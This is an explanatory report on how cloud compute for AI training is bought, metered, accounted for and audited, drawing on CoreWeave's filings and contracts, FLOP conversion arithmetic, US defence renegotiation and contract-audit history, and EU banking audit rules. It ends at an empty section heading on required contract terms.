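# Financial audit and disclosure of cloud computing used for AI training

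## How AI training compute is bought, metered and recorded

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. "Compute" means both that arithmetic and the capacity to do it. Specialised chips called AI accelerators do the work, and training the largest models takes tens of thousands of them at once. Many developers do not own enough accelerators, so they rent them from cloud providers, companies that run data centres and sell time on the machines inside. The best-known providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. CoreWeave, an American company that went public in March 2025, sells mainly to AI developers.

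Governments have begun to impose legal duties based on how much compute goes into a model, but often their only evidence of that amount is what the developer reports. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between developers and regulators, partly because the providers already hold much of the relevant data. Providers keep contracts, usage logs and bills. This section follows one purchase from the contract to the accounts to show what these records contain and what an auditor could learn from them.

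### From the contract to the invoice

Cloud providers usually bill for AI computing by the accelerator-hour, which is one chip rented for one hour. At an illustrative price of $2 per accelerator-hour, a developer that reserves 10,000 accelerators for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, would owe $20 million. Real commitments tend to run much longer. The weighted average length of CoreWeave's contracts grew from four years to five during 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

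Buyers of AI training compute usually sign a master agreement, which sets general terms such as liability, security and confidentiality, and an order form, which sets the price and quantity. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025, is public because CoreWeave filed it with the US securities regulator. It defines a reserved instance as "exclusive use of a specified amount and type of compute configuration" and leaves the amount, type and rate to order forms, whose terms are confidential. The agreement lets OpenAI use the machines for its "business operations", a broad term that covers both training a new model and answering customers' questions with an existing one.

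Most reserved capacity is sold on take-or-pay terms, meaning the customer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the machines. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report for January to March of that year, attributes 98% of revenue to customer commitments. Under CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, if CoreWeave terminates because Meta breaches the agreement, Meta owes all the remaining fees, less whatever CoreWeave earns by reselling the reserved servers. A payment therefore proves that somebody had a right to the capacity, but it is weaker evidence that anybody used it. For example, Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers leave unused through 2032. Nvidia's payments under that deal would not show whether it then used the chips.

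Next the provider allocates a cluster, a group of computers wired together so that they can share one job. Each computer, or node, may hold several accelerators. The allocation log records which nodes were assigned to a customer account and when the assignment began. This can be well after the contract was signed. CoreWeave's committed contracts, for example, generally start on a fixed date or when it delivers the capacity. The network layout also affects which nodes can take part in the same parallel training job, because they must be able to communicate with each other.

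Heim and colleagues found that providers bill on-demand nodes in units from seconds to hours, and reserved nodes in units from days to months. Customers owe the fee for a reserved cluster whether or not they use it, so the measurement that affects payment is availability, meaning whether the promised machines were running. CoreWeave subtracts the credits it expects to owe customers for unavailable machines when it estimates future revenue from contracts. No major provider publishes its exact procedure for allocating, measuring and invoicing usage, although Heim and colleagues point out that every provider must have internal systems that do this accurately.

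Providers also collect technical data that does not appear on invoices. They routinely record power draw and traffic between nodes for maintenance, and some also record how busy each chip is. How much a provider may keep depends partly on its contract with the customer, as CoreWeave's two published agreements show. The Meta agreement lets CoreWeave monitor Meta's use of the service and compile statistics and metadata about it. The OpenAI agreement forbids such collection except for data on CoreWeave's own performance, such as uptime, error rates and capacity utilisation, and those statistics must not be enough to reveal OpenAI's confidential information. An auditor might therefore find that CoreWeave holds more data on Meta's use than on OpenAI's.

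Under its agreement with Meta, CoreWeave bills on-demand use monthly in arrears. It bills reserved capacity on the schedule in the order form, which may require payment up front.

### The entries in two sets of books

In the example, the developer pays $5 million on signing and the rest over the following weeks. The entries below broadly follow US accounting rules.

When the developer signs the contract, it has a future commitment of $20 million, which belongs in the notes to its accounts if the amount is material. The $5 million advance is a prepaid asset. As the hours elapse, the developer records the cost as an expense, classified by what it used the machines for. Compute for training goes to research and development, and compute for serving paying customers goes to cost of revenue. This classification is the only place where the ledger shows what the compute was used for, and it depends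 on the developer's own allocation.

A long reservation may count as a lease or as a service contract. It is a lease if it gives the customer control of an identified asset for a period. A long lease, unlike a service contract, puts an asset and a matching debt on the customer's balance sheet. Exclusive use of a cluster looks like a lease, but the OpenAI agreement also lets CoreWeave substitute like-kind hardware within limits, and a supplier's freedom to substitute can count against lease treatment. Accountants have to judge which treatment applies, so two developers with identical clusters could report quite different accounts.

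The provider's entries mirror the customer's. The provider reports signed but undelivered work as a "remaining performance obligation". CoreWeave had $98.8 billion of it at the end of March 2026, with 36% due to become revenue within two years. CoreWeave records advance payments as deferred revenue ($7.5 billion at the same date) until it delivers the hours. Its press release for the following quarter, *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026), reports a "revenue backlog" of about $104 billion. Backlog also includes other amounts that CoreWeave expects to earn under committed contracts, so the two totals can't be compared to measure growth.

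Buying the chips counts as capital spending. CoreWeave spent $7.7 billion on property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, against revenue of $2.1 billion, and it depreciates the equipment over its useful life. It also leases data centres, and carried $10.2 billion of operating-lease assets. The "cost of revenue" line is a poor guide to the cost of supplying compute. It was $716 million for the quarter, while depreciation and amortisation alone were $1,147 million, so a large part of that charge must be recorded in other lines.

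None of this identifies a training run, and it barely identifies a customer. CoreWeave's quarterly report attributes 45% of revenue to "Customer A" and 20% to "Customer B". Readers can sometimes identify a customer by comparing documents. The same report mentions a strategic customer that received shares worth $350 million in March 2025, which CoreWeave books as a contract incentive. In a press release that month, CoreWeave (2025) announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion, along with $350 million of stock for OpenAI. The matching share amount and date identify the strategic customer as OpenAI. A contract's headline value can overstate the net price, because a supplier that gives its customer shares is in effect giving a discount. The announcement lists the contract's purpose as "model training and services", without a breakdown between the two.

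The table sets out what each record normally contains.

| Record | Holder | Price | Capacity | Time | Customer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master agreement | Both parties | No | No | Start date | Yes | General words only |
| Order form | Both parties | Yes | Yes | Agreed term | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Allocation log | Provider | No | Yes | Yes | Account | No |
| Usage meter and technical data | Provider | No | Yes | Yes | Account | Indirect signs |
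| Invoice | Both parties | Yes | Usually | Billing period | Yes | No |
| Provider's published accounts | Public | Totals | No | Quarter or year | Often a letter | No |
| Developer's ledger | Developer | Yes | No | Quarter or year | Itself | Broad category |
| Developer's job records | Developer | No | Yes | Yes | Itself | Yes |

Only the developer's own job records, which include the code, data and settings of each run, show plainly what the compute was used for. Cloud services are typically designed so that the provider cannot inspect or keep this material. CoreWeave also has little contractual reason to try. If OpenAI used the service unlawfully or broke the acceptable use policy, CoreWeave's only remedy would be an indemnity, and it could not terminate the contract on that ground.

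### Training, experiments and inference

AI compute can be used for experiments, training or inference. Training is the process by which a model learns from data. Heim and colleagues divide a model's life into design, training, enhancement and deployment. During design, researchers run experiments to try out architectures, algorithms and datasets, and people outside the company never hear about most of these runs. Heim and colleagues use "training" in a narrower sense, for the large initial run, or pre-training, and "enhancement" for further tuning of the trained model on smaller datasets. The final training run follows the experiments and produces the released model. Inference is the running of a trained model, whether for customers or inside the company.

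Training and inference can overlap. Reinforcement learning, a common method of enhancing a model, has the model produce many answers and then adjusts it according to how good they were. Producing the answers is technically inference, but its purpose is training.

The invoice for the 10 million accelerator-hours is the same whether or not the developer trained a large model. The developer may have used 2 million hours on experiments, 6 million on the final training run and 1 million on inference, and left 1 million idle while engineers fixed a fault in their own code. Or it may have run no large training job and used the hours to serve a chatbot for six weeks.

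### When the developer owns the chips

Some developers buy their accelerators or belong to a company that also runs a cloud, so they have no rental contract and no invoice for accelerator-hours. The available records are instead a purchase invoice from the server manufacturer, an entry in the register of fixed assets, a yearly depreciation charge, electricity bills, and the cluster's job-scheduling logs. The developer holds nearly all of these. The chip seller knows how many chips it shipped but has no commercial reason to know how the buyer uses them.

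The hourly cost of computing also depends on how long accountants estimate the equipment will last. Suppose an accelerator, with its share of the server and the network, costs $40,000. Spread over five years of continuous operation, that is about $0.91 an hour before power and staff. Over six years, the same computing costs about $0.76 an hour. CoreWeave lists the useful lives of its equipment among the significant estimates in its accounts, and a developer with its own data centres has to make the same estimate.

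If a cloud division charges an AI laboratory in the same corporate group for compute, the charge does not appear in the group's combined accounts, because standard practice removes transactions between members of a group. A law that covered only sales to outside customers would miss this compute. Heim and colleagues argued that an AI company should not be able to escape oversight by labelling its usage as internal, so their scheme includes firms that supply compute mainly to themselves.

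### Converting accelerator-hours into FLOP

Rules about training compute use a different unit from accountants: the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The conversion is

FLOP = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Peak FLOP/s is the most operations the chip can do per second, and utilisation is the share of that peak that a workload achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give essentially this formula for cloud providers to calculate each customer's compute. If utilisation has not been measured, they would let the provider use billed accelerator-hours with a default assumption, or infer the figure from power consumption.

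With illustrative inputs it works out as follows:

- $20 million ÷ $2 per hour = 10 million accelerator-hours
- 10 million × 3,600 = 3.6 × 10^10 accelerator-seconds
- at a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP
- at 35% utilisation, about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Each input can vary, and a change in price or utilisation changes the result in proportion. Peak speed also varies, because the same chip does more operations per second on less precise numbers. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With those inputs and a peak of 10^15 operations per second, the formula gives 1.6 × 10^26, so they presumably assumed a lower peak or left some slack. Two reasonable calculations can therefore differ by about 60%, which matters when an estimate is close to a legal limit.

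A larger problem with the $20 million example is that the compute estimate covers the whole reservation. If only 6 million of the hours went into the final run, that run used about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Idle hours, when chips do no work but are still billed under take-or-pay, are a separate loss from low utilisation. Heim and colleagues therefore treat an estimate from rented capacity as an upper limit on what any single workload consumed. That limit applies only to compute rented from one provider, though, and a developer may rent from several.

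Total FLOP also does not measure speed. Ten thousand chips running for 1,000 hours and 1,000 chips running for 10,000 hours give the same total, but the smaller cluster needs almost fourteen months. Avellar and Grunewald therefore separate total FLOP, which is relevant to rules about training runs, from FLOP/s, which is relevant to limits on the capacity a customer may have at any one time.

### Disclosure, audit and verification

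People use "audit" loosely for several activities that would tell a regulator quite different things about the $20 million.

Disclosure is a duty to give information to the public, investors or a regulator, whether or not anyone checks it. For example, CoreWeave's quarterly report contains unaudited figures. Confidentiality clauses in cloud contracts keep prices and quantities private, but a disclosure law would override them. Under both published agreements, CoreWeave may hand over confidential information when a court, a government body or a law requires it, after trying to warn the customer in time to object.

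A financial audit is an independent check that a company's accounts are free of material misstatement. For this purchase, the provider's auditor would check that the contract existed, that the provider delivered the capacity, that $20 million was the right amount and that it was recorded in the right quarter. The auditor gives reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not certainty. Auditors test the systems that produce transactions and samples of the transactions, rather than every invoice, and a careful fraud between two companies can get past them.

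Materiality is the threshold below which an auditor treats an error as unimportant to readers of the accounts. It has no fixed value, but a common starting point for a company without steady profits is 0.5% to 1% of revenue, which the auditor adjusts for circumstances such as signs of fraud. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, 0.5% is $50 million, so an auditor could treat it as immaterial if the entire 10^25 FLOP purchase in the example were recorded in the wrong expense line. The error would not harm investors, but it might cause a regulator counting FLOP to miss a model. CoreWeave's filing of its OpenAI agreement is a small real example of the same difference between what matters to investors and what matters to others. The company redacted passages, including payment periods and liability caps, on the stated ground that they were confidential and not material.

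CoreWeave acknowledges material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting, the checks meant to catch significant errors before they reach the accounts. Its 2025 annual report includes no auditor's attestation on those controls, which US rules do not at first require of a newly listed company. CoreWeave's usage logs may still be accurate, but a regulator who wanted to rely on them could not assume that the controls behind them work.

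A contract audit is narrower and more detailed. It checks a supplier's records under a right granted by a contract or procurement law. For compute, an auditor would check whether the provider delivered 10 million accelerator-hours and charged the agreed rate. The published text of the OpenAI agreement, which omits the exhibits and redacted passages, gives neither party a right to audit the bills.

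Use verification means establishing what computing was done, as opposed to what somebody paid for. It needs technical evidence, whose reliability depends on who might want to falsify it. Heim and colleagues judge that a customer would find it very hard or impossible to alter billing data such as hardware type and hours. A dishonest provider could still falsify this data because it writes the log itself. Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of the checks they propose rely to some degree on documents from the companies under scrutiny, which those companies could falsify.

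### Three links to establish

To get from a payment to a conclusion about AI training, a regulator has to establish three links.

One claim is that the $20 million paid for 10,000 accelerators of a known type for 1,000 hours. The order form, the allocation log and the invoice can show this, and an ordinary auditor knows how to test all three if the provider and the developer are separate companies.

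The regulator must also convert capacity into work done, in this case 10 million available hours into a number of FLOP. Invoices don't show how busy the chips were, so the regulator needs to measure this or assume it.

Some of the FLOP a cluster performs go into the final training run of a particular model, and the rest go into experiments, inference or failed jobs. The developer knows the split, and the cloud provider can sometimes infer part of it from the pattern of activity on the machines. Both companies' accounts show, at best, one line for research and another for cost of revenue.

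## Profit limits and contract audit in US defence procurement

To learn how much of a cloud bill paid for training, a regulator would have to split a company's costs by purpose. US defence officials have worked on a similar problem since the 1930s. Companies that sold aircraft or cloth to the armed forces often sold to civilians too, and Congress wanted to know how much they earned from the military sales. From 1934 it gave officials a series of powers to inspect suppliers' accounts and take back profits. The profit limits are gone, but contract auditors still check what suppliers used their labour and equipment for.

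### From a profit cap to renegotiation

The first limits on profit from individual defence contracts came in the Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934, for naval ships and aircraft, and the Merchant Marine Act of 1936, according to *The Operations And Activities Of The Renegotiation Board*, a 1973 review by the General Accounting Office (GAO). GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress. Under Vinson-Trammell, a builder had to repay any profit above 10% of the contract price and report its costs under oath. To enforce the cap, the act also required the builder to let officials inspect its plant and audit its books.

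This kind of cap is easy to calculate but gives the builder little reason to keep costs down. If a ship costs $90 million to build, the builder can charge $100 million and keep the $10 million profit. If the costs double and the navy accepts a price of $200 million, the allowed profit doubles to $20 million. Congress changed the rate twice in 1940, to about 8% and then back to 12% for aircraft, before suspending the cap in favour of a general tax on excess profits.

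After the United States entered the Second World War, the armed services ordered huge quantities of new kinds of weapons, and neither they nor the manufacturers could estimate the costs. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, described the problem in an affidavit that appears in the Supreme Court's *Lichter v. United States* (1948). His department opposed a flat percentage limit on profits because it would slow production, treat many contractors unfairly and be too generous to others. The House of Representatives voted for one anyway in March 1942. The services offered a substitute, based on refunds that they had already begun to negotiate with willing contractors. Congress enacted it in April and also let officials set the refund themselves if a contractor would not agree.

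Under a process officials called renegotiation, work started at a price based on the best available estimate. Once both sides knew the actual costs, they settled how much of the profit the contractor should keep. A Senate committee under Harry Truman defended this in 1943, arguing that contractors could usually protect themselves against losses through other contract terms, while the public often had no comparable protection against overpaying.

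By June 1947 officials had finished 115,535 cases from the fiscal years 1942 to 1946. Almost three quarters ended without a refund, 25% in an agreed refund, and only 1.4% in a refund that officials ordered. Gross recoveries came to $10.4 billion, on more than $190 billion of contracts, according to the government's brief in *Lichter*. But contractors received credit for the tax on those profits, so the government's net gain was about $3.1 billion.

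### The Supreme Court's approval

Jacob and Jennie Lichter ran a fireproofing business in Cincinnati. In 1942 they took on nine subcontracts from other companies for war construction, worth $710,224 in total. The Under Secretary of War decided that $70,000 of their profit was excessive, which left them owing about $27,000 after the tax credit. The Lichters objected that they had won the work by competitive bidding, that none of the subcontracts had a renegotiation clause, and that they had signed four of the nine before the Renegotiation Act was passed.

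The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order under the war powers of Congress, in particular the power "to raise and support Armies". The court reasoned that if Congress could conscript soldiers, it could also control the profits on their equipment. It rejected the complaint that the term "excessive profits" was too vague, although it warned that officials could grossly abuse the procedure. The power covered suppliers who had no contract with the government, but it was limited to wartime contracts for war goods that the government would ultimately pay for and on which final payment had not yet been made.

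One of the other companies in the joined cases combed wool on commission for private firms. It knew that some of the wool was for government contracts but not where the rest went. A cloud provider is in much the same position. The court enforced the refunds but did not decide how much of the wool company's work the Act covered, because the company had not taken that question to the Tax Court.

### How the Renegotiation Board worked

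Congress revived renegotiation during the Korean War with the *Renegotiation Act of 1951* (U.S. Congress, 1951). In the Act's opening declaration of policy, Congress justified the law by pointing to the "extensive funds" it had provided for defence. The main change from the earlier wartime law was an independent five-member board, according to *Practices and Procedures Under the Renegotiation Act of 1951* (Administrative Conference of the United States, 1970). The departments that bought the goods had previously run the process.

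By the early 1970s, a company had to file a report if its sales under covered contracts and subcontracts exceeded $1 million in its fiscal year. The Act covered the Defense Department, NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission and several other agencies. Companies under common control had to add their sales together, so they could not get under the limit by splitting up. The Board received about 5,000 of these reports a year.

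The company separated its covered sales from its other sales in its report and divided its costs between the two. Accountants at the Board's headquarters checked the report on paper, and other staff then screened out companies whose profits were plainly reasonable. Headquarters cleared 91% of the filings in fiscal year 1972. Each of the rest went to one of two regional boards, where an accountant and a "renegotiator" examined the company's accounting system and how it had divided its costs.

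Regional accountants often changed the figures. In the 800 filings they processed in 1970, they raised reported profits by a net $191 million, or almost 27%. Some companies had charged civilian expenses to defence work, and others had reported the costs of defence work but left out some of the revenue. This is decent evidence that a company's own split between defence and civilian work can be badly wrong in its own favour. However, screeners had already picked out these 800 filings for a closer look, and the Board did not run the same analysis on the thousands it had cleared.

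An error in the cost split also affected the calculated return on capital, because the Board divided a company's capital between defence and civilian business in proportion to costs. In 37 cases that GAO compared, the accountants' corrections raised the average return on capital by 33%.

No formula determined how much profit was excessive. The Act listed factors to consider, including the company's efficiency, the reasonableness of its costs, the risk it took, the source of its capital and the complexity of the work, but the Board had no written guidance on how to weigh them. One regional official described a rule of thumb that left large contractors with a profit of less than 10% of sales and small ones with 10% to 14%. GAO reviewed 209 cases in which the contractor had refused to agree, and the five-member Board had accepted the regional board's figure in only 85.

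The Board usually judged a company's whole year of defence business at once, which let high profits hide behind low ones. GAO gave the example of a contractor that filed for four affiliated companies, in ship repair, tug and barge charter, oceanographic instruments and dredging:

| Company | Sales | Profit | Profit as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $616,000 | −$36,000 | −5.8% |
| B | $3,570,000 | $242,000 | 6.8% |
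| C | $2,505,000 | $1,116,000 | 44.6% |
| D | $498,000 | $61,000 | 12.3% |
| Total | $7,189,000 | $1,383,000 | 19.2% |

The Board took back $275,000, which left the group with a profit of about 16%. If it had looked at company C alone, it would have taken much more. A single line for research and development in an AI developer's accounts can hide one very large training run in the same way.

A company that accepted the Board's figure signed a refund agreement. Otherwise the Board issued an order, and the company had 90 days to appeal. The department that did the most business with the company then collected the money or deducted it from later payments. The Board did not pursue amounts below a minimum, which it raised from $40,000 to $80,000 in fiscal year 1973.

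Between 1951 and June 1972 the Renegotiation Board found more than $1.1 billion of excessive profits, or $468 million after tax credits. By June 1974 it had made 4,572 findings totalling over $1.233 billion, according to GAO's *Causes of Excessive Profits on Defense and Space Contracts*. These sums are small relative to the sales involved. In fiscal year 1972 the Board reviewed about $31 billion of sales and found $40 million of excessive profits, a little over 0.1%.

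### Complaints, replies and the end of renegotiation

Contractors complained that compliance was expensive. Eight of them opened their records to GAO in 1977, and their estimates of the annual cost ranged from $16,600 to $1.7 million. GAO (1979) accepted that some of the cost was real but could not say how much. No company had recorded the time as people spent it, so employees or their supervisors had to estimate the hours many months later. GAO could confirm employees' salaries but often found no objective evidence of how much time they had spent on renegotiation. An auditor who arrived at a data centre months later would have the same problem if nobody had logged the computing jobs as they ran. The companies also told GAO that abolishing the Act would eliminate only a few staff positions, which suggests that much of the claimed cost was a share of salaries they would have paid anyway.

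Renegotiation was also slow. About two years normally passed between the award of a contract and the filing that included its sales. Contractors then appealed about 75% of the Board's orders in court in the six years before GAO's 1973 review. In 1971 Congress moved these appeals to a different court, where the burden of proof fell on the government instead of the contractor. A Board official told GAO that the Defense Department had not found the Board's data useful because it was out of date.

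The effect on incentives is harder to assess. A company that cut its costs under a fixed price increased its profit, but the Board could take part of the increase. Supporters replied that the Board had to take efficiency into account, and that the alternatives were worse. The Truman committee thought that high corporate taxes encouraged higher costs, and that contracts paying a company's costs plus a profit strongly tended to raise them. The reply about efficiency is only partly convincing, because without published weights for the factors, a manager could not know how much of a saving the company would keep.

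About one third of defence sales from 1961 to 1970 escaped review because of the $1 million floor, the exemptions and the companies that failed to comply. Most findings of excessive profit concerned small firms making low-technology goods such as textiles and ordnance. The large weapons makers rarely had to pay, partly because they could average their profits across divisions.

Congress let the Renegotiation Act lapse for new business in September 1976. In March 1977, GAO's *Proposed Legislation To Revise and Extend the Renegotiation Act of 1951* supported a bill to make the Renegotiation Board permanent and extend its work to every government agency, but the Board closed in March 1979. The old Vinson-Trammell profit cap then came back into force. GAO's *Profit Limitation Statutes* (1980), a testimony to Congress, called the cap outdated, and Congress repealed it in 1981.

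When defence spending rose sharply in the 1980s, a new bill proposed to bring renegotiation back. In *H.R. 3020* (1985), its comments on the bill, GAO now recommended instead that contractors be required to report their profits and that the government study the results periodically. Officials would use the studies to set profit policy for future contracts, not to reclaim past profits.

### Certified cost data and contract audit today

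The system that survived grew out of a narrower complaint. In the late 1950s GAO found that contractors were overcharging on contracts without competition because the government did not know their costs. Congress responded with the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962. Before the two sides agree on a price, the contractor must give the government its cost or pricing data and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. These data are facts, such as a supplier's quotation or the labour hours on an earlier batch, not judgements about the future.

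If a contractor certifies that a component costs $50,000 when it already has a quotation for $40,000, the price of a contract for 200 of them is at least $2 million too high. The government can recover the overpayment with interest if it shows that the data were defective and that it paid more because it relied on them. It does not have to prove that the contractor meant to deceive. A contractor that disclosed everything and then finds a cheaper supplier after signing can keep the saving. The Act therefore avoids the incentive problem of renegotiation, because it adjusts the price for defects in the data disclosed during bargaining, regardless of the contractor's eventual profit.

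In 2024 the defence company Raytheon agreed to pay $428 million to settle allegations of defective pricing. Defective pricing has been a particular problem in subcontracts. Auditors examined 2,066 subcontracts between 1987 and 1990 and found it in 43% of them.

For contracts signed after June 30, 2026, the duty to certify applies only above $10 million. The threshold had been $2.5 million since October 2025. No certificate is needed if there is adequate price competition, if law or regulation sets the price, or if the product or service is commercial. The statute that raised the threshold also exempts "nontraditional defense contractors", which are companies that have had no contract under the full Cost Accounting Standards in the past year.

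The Cost Accounting Standards are rules on how contractors assign costs to government work. In 1970, Congress created a board to write them. Their central requirement is consistency. A contractor must use the same methods when it estimates, records and reports a cost. It also may not charge one kind of cost directly to a government contract and then charge the government for a share of the same kind of cost as overhead. Large contractors have to file a description of their accounting practices, which auditors can compare with what the companies actually do.

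The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) does most of the checking. The Defense Department set it up in 1965 to replace the separate audit offices of the armed services. DCAA auditors review a contractor's estimates before the award and its cost claims during the work. After the award, they can also check whether the certified data were true.

### What the auditors test about use

The earlier example of a developer that rents 10 million accelerator-hours for $20 million can illustrate these methods. Suppose the developer also does research for the Defense Department under a contract that reimburses its costs, and charges 2 million of the hours to that contract.

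An auditor would first ask whether those hours belong to the contract. Under federal procurement rules, a cost belongs to a contract if the company incurred it specifically for that contract. If a cost benefits several projects, part of it can belong to the contract, provided the company can divide it in reasonable proportion to the benefit. A share of the general cost of running the business can also belong. The developer would have to produce records that link the 2 million hours to the defence project. If it could not, the government's contracting officer could refuse to pay. The contractor therefore has a strong reason to keep good logs, unlike a private customer of a private cloud.

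The auditor would also check that the labour and equipment exist. In DCAA "floor checks", auditors visit a workplace, often without notice, to confirm that the people who have charged time to a contract are there and working on it. They similarly check whether materials arrived and whether the contractor used them. A floor check would be less informative in a data centre. The auditor could count the chips, but a rack of accelerators looks the same whichever job is running, so the evidence of use would again have to come from logs.

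Shared costs are the hardest part. The usual method is to put them in a pool and divide them by some measure of activity, in this case accelerator-hours:

contract's share = shared cost × contract's hours ÷ total hours

In the example, 1 million of the 10 million hours were idle. If the developer divides by all 10 million hours, the government's share is $4 million. If it divides by the 9 million hours in which the chips did some work, the share is about $4.44 million. The computing is identical in both cases, and the extra amount of about $440,000 is the government's share of the cost of the idle time. Either method might be defensible, but the Cost Accounting Standards stop the developer from switching between them to suit itself.

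These tests get closer to use verification than an audit of financial statements does, because the auditor traces a cost to a particular job. But the auditor checks only whether the job was part of the contract. The auditor could confirm that all 2 million hours went to the defence project without learning whether they were used to train one large model or run a thousand small experiments, since the price is the same.

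The quality of the audits has varied too. In 2009 GAO found that DCAA auditors had failed to follow basic standards in 65 of 69 audits, and it criticised the agency's lack of independence from contractors. The Defense Department's inspector general reported the same year that Boeing had been slow to answer a request for information, and that a DCAA manager had responded by ordering a subordinate to change the audit report in Boeing's favour. In a case like that, a regulator of AI training with full legal access would still get a worthless report.

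### Fixed prices and the *Merck* decision

The government has more access to a contractor's costs under a contract that reimburses them than under a fixed-price contract, because only the first requires it to see the costs to know what it owes.

The leading case is *Bowsher v. Merck*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983. Merck had sold medicines to the Defense Department and the Veterans Administration at fixed prices from its catalogue. It sold the same products to the public and did not have to provide cost data. However, the contracts contained a standard clause that let the head of GAO examine records "directly pertinent" to them. GAO asked for Merck's cost records, including those for research and marketing.

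The court allowed GAO to see records of direct costs, such as manufacturing and delivery. It refused access to records of research and development, marketing, distribution and administration, except where Merck had counted these as direct costs. The majority reasoned that Congress had included the word "directly" to protect companies from open-ended inspection, and that a right to see all indirect costs would make the word meaningless. The objection is that research can account for a large part of a drug's price, so an auditor cannot tell whether the price is reasonable without the research records.

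AI companies resemble Merck in this respect. If a federal agency buys access to an AI model at the developer's published price, GAO might be able to see records of the compute that answers the agency's questions, because that compute is similar to a manufacturing cost. But the compute that trained the model is research and development, and the court ruled that GAO cannot examine records of those costs. The standard clause also does not require a company to create records it would not otherwise keep.

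### The exemption for commercial services

Cloud computing sold widely to businesses will usually count as a commercial service. When it does, a provider selling it to the Pentagon does not have to certify its costs, and the Cost Accounting Standards generally do not apply.

Renegotiation had a similar exemption for standard commercial articles and services. To qualify, the seller had to charge the government no more than the lowest price for comparable civilian sales, and at least 55% of the sales of the article, or of a class of similar articles, had to fall outside renegotiation. GAO thought computers and semiconductors were among the products that might be exempt. Supporters argued that the commercial market already produced fair prices, and that the government should not expect to pay less than the public unless the seller agreed. Opponents answered that a fair price for an ordinary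 customer could be excessive on a very large order, and that many exempt items sold only to the government, so no commercial market had tested their prices. GAO was also concerned that the catalogue price of an item with only one supplier could include an unusually high margin.

Neither side could settle the argument because nobody knew how much profit the exemption covered. Exempt commercial sales came to about 3% of the sales that the Board reviewed, but the Board believed it had no authority to collect profit data on them. GAO recommended that Congress require the Board to collect the data.

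GAO's concern about weak competition applies today to the largest AI clusters, which only a few companies can supply. Abolishing the exemption would give a regulator little information about training, however, because the resulting data would cover a provider's cost of serving the government but not what its private customers do with their machines.

### When a private developer rents from a private cloud

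All the audit rights that survive today arise from sales to the government. A company agrees to open its books as a term of the contract, and it can refuse the contract if it dislikes the terms. When one private company rents computers from another, a regulator needs another source of authority to inspect the books.

The rights could extend along the supply chain. If the government buys services from an AI developer, it can require cost data from the developer's subcontractors, including a cloud provider, unless an exemption applies. But this covers only the compute charged to the government contract. The U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in *Lichter* does not obviously go further, because the case concerned war goods that the government was ultimately paying for.

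Congress could instead require any company that sells AI to the government to open all its training records, whoever paid for the training. This would cover only developers who want federal business. It would also conflict with current policy. The exemption for nontraditional contractors exists to attract companies that find the normal audit rules burdensome, and many AI developers probably qualify for it.

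Tax law is a closer precedent, since the tax authority inspects private companies' books without buying anything from them. The federal tax credit for research can cover payments to use another company's computers for qualifying research. A developer that claims the credit for its cloud bills must be able to show that it used the computers for such research. Federal officials therefore already have a reason, in some cases, to ask what a private customer used a private cloud for. The precedent has considerable limits, because claiming the credit is voluntary, experiments can qualify as well as training runs, and confidentiality law restricts what tax officials may share with other agencies.

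A more direct basis would be the general power of Congress to regulate interstate commerce. Congress could require cloud providers to keep and report usage records, without relying on a government purchase or a tax claim. There are other routes to similar information. US officials have used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, as a basis for AI reporting, and European financial law requires banks to obtain audit rights in their contracts with cloud providers.

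A general inspection law would have to respect the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, which is less of an obstacle when a company has agreed to an audit by contract. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no opportunity to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. A cloud provider's customer logs are similar enough that a law allowing their inspection would probably need to offer such a review, unless the courts treated cloud computing as one of the few closely regulated industries with weaker protection.

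Enforcement would also have to work differently, because a government buyer can refuse to pay for a cost that lacks records, while a regulator who is not paying has to rely on penalties. The Renegotiation Board's penalties were almost useless. Failing to file was an offence only if it was wilful, which was hard to prove. By June 1964 the Board had referred 124 such cases to the Justice Department, and at most one led to a fine. Tax officials later added a section on defence sales to company tax returns to help the Board, but companies left it blank. Late filers also gained by waiting, because they paid no interest on the profits they had to return. GAO proposed that, as in the tax system, a late company should owe interest or a fixed charge unless it could show reasonable cause for the delay. The Board would then no longer have to prove intent.

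## Audit rights over cloud providers in European banking law

The European Union opens cloud companies to inspection through rules on their customers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to include audit rights in their contracts for important technology services. This access doesn't depend on the government being the buyer, as it does when US auditors inspect a defence supplier's books.

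The purpose is to keep the financial system running when technology fails. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025 and traced about 29% of them to outside providers, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. One failure can hit many firms at once. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that a Google Cloud outage in October 2026 affected several firms in Europe for hours.

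### The required contract terms

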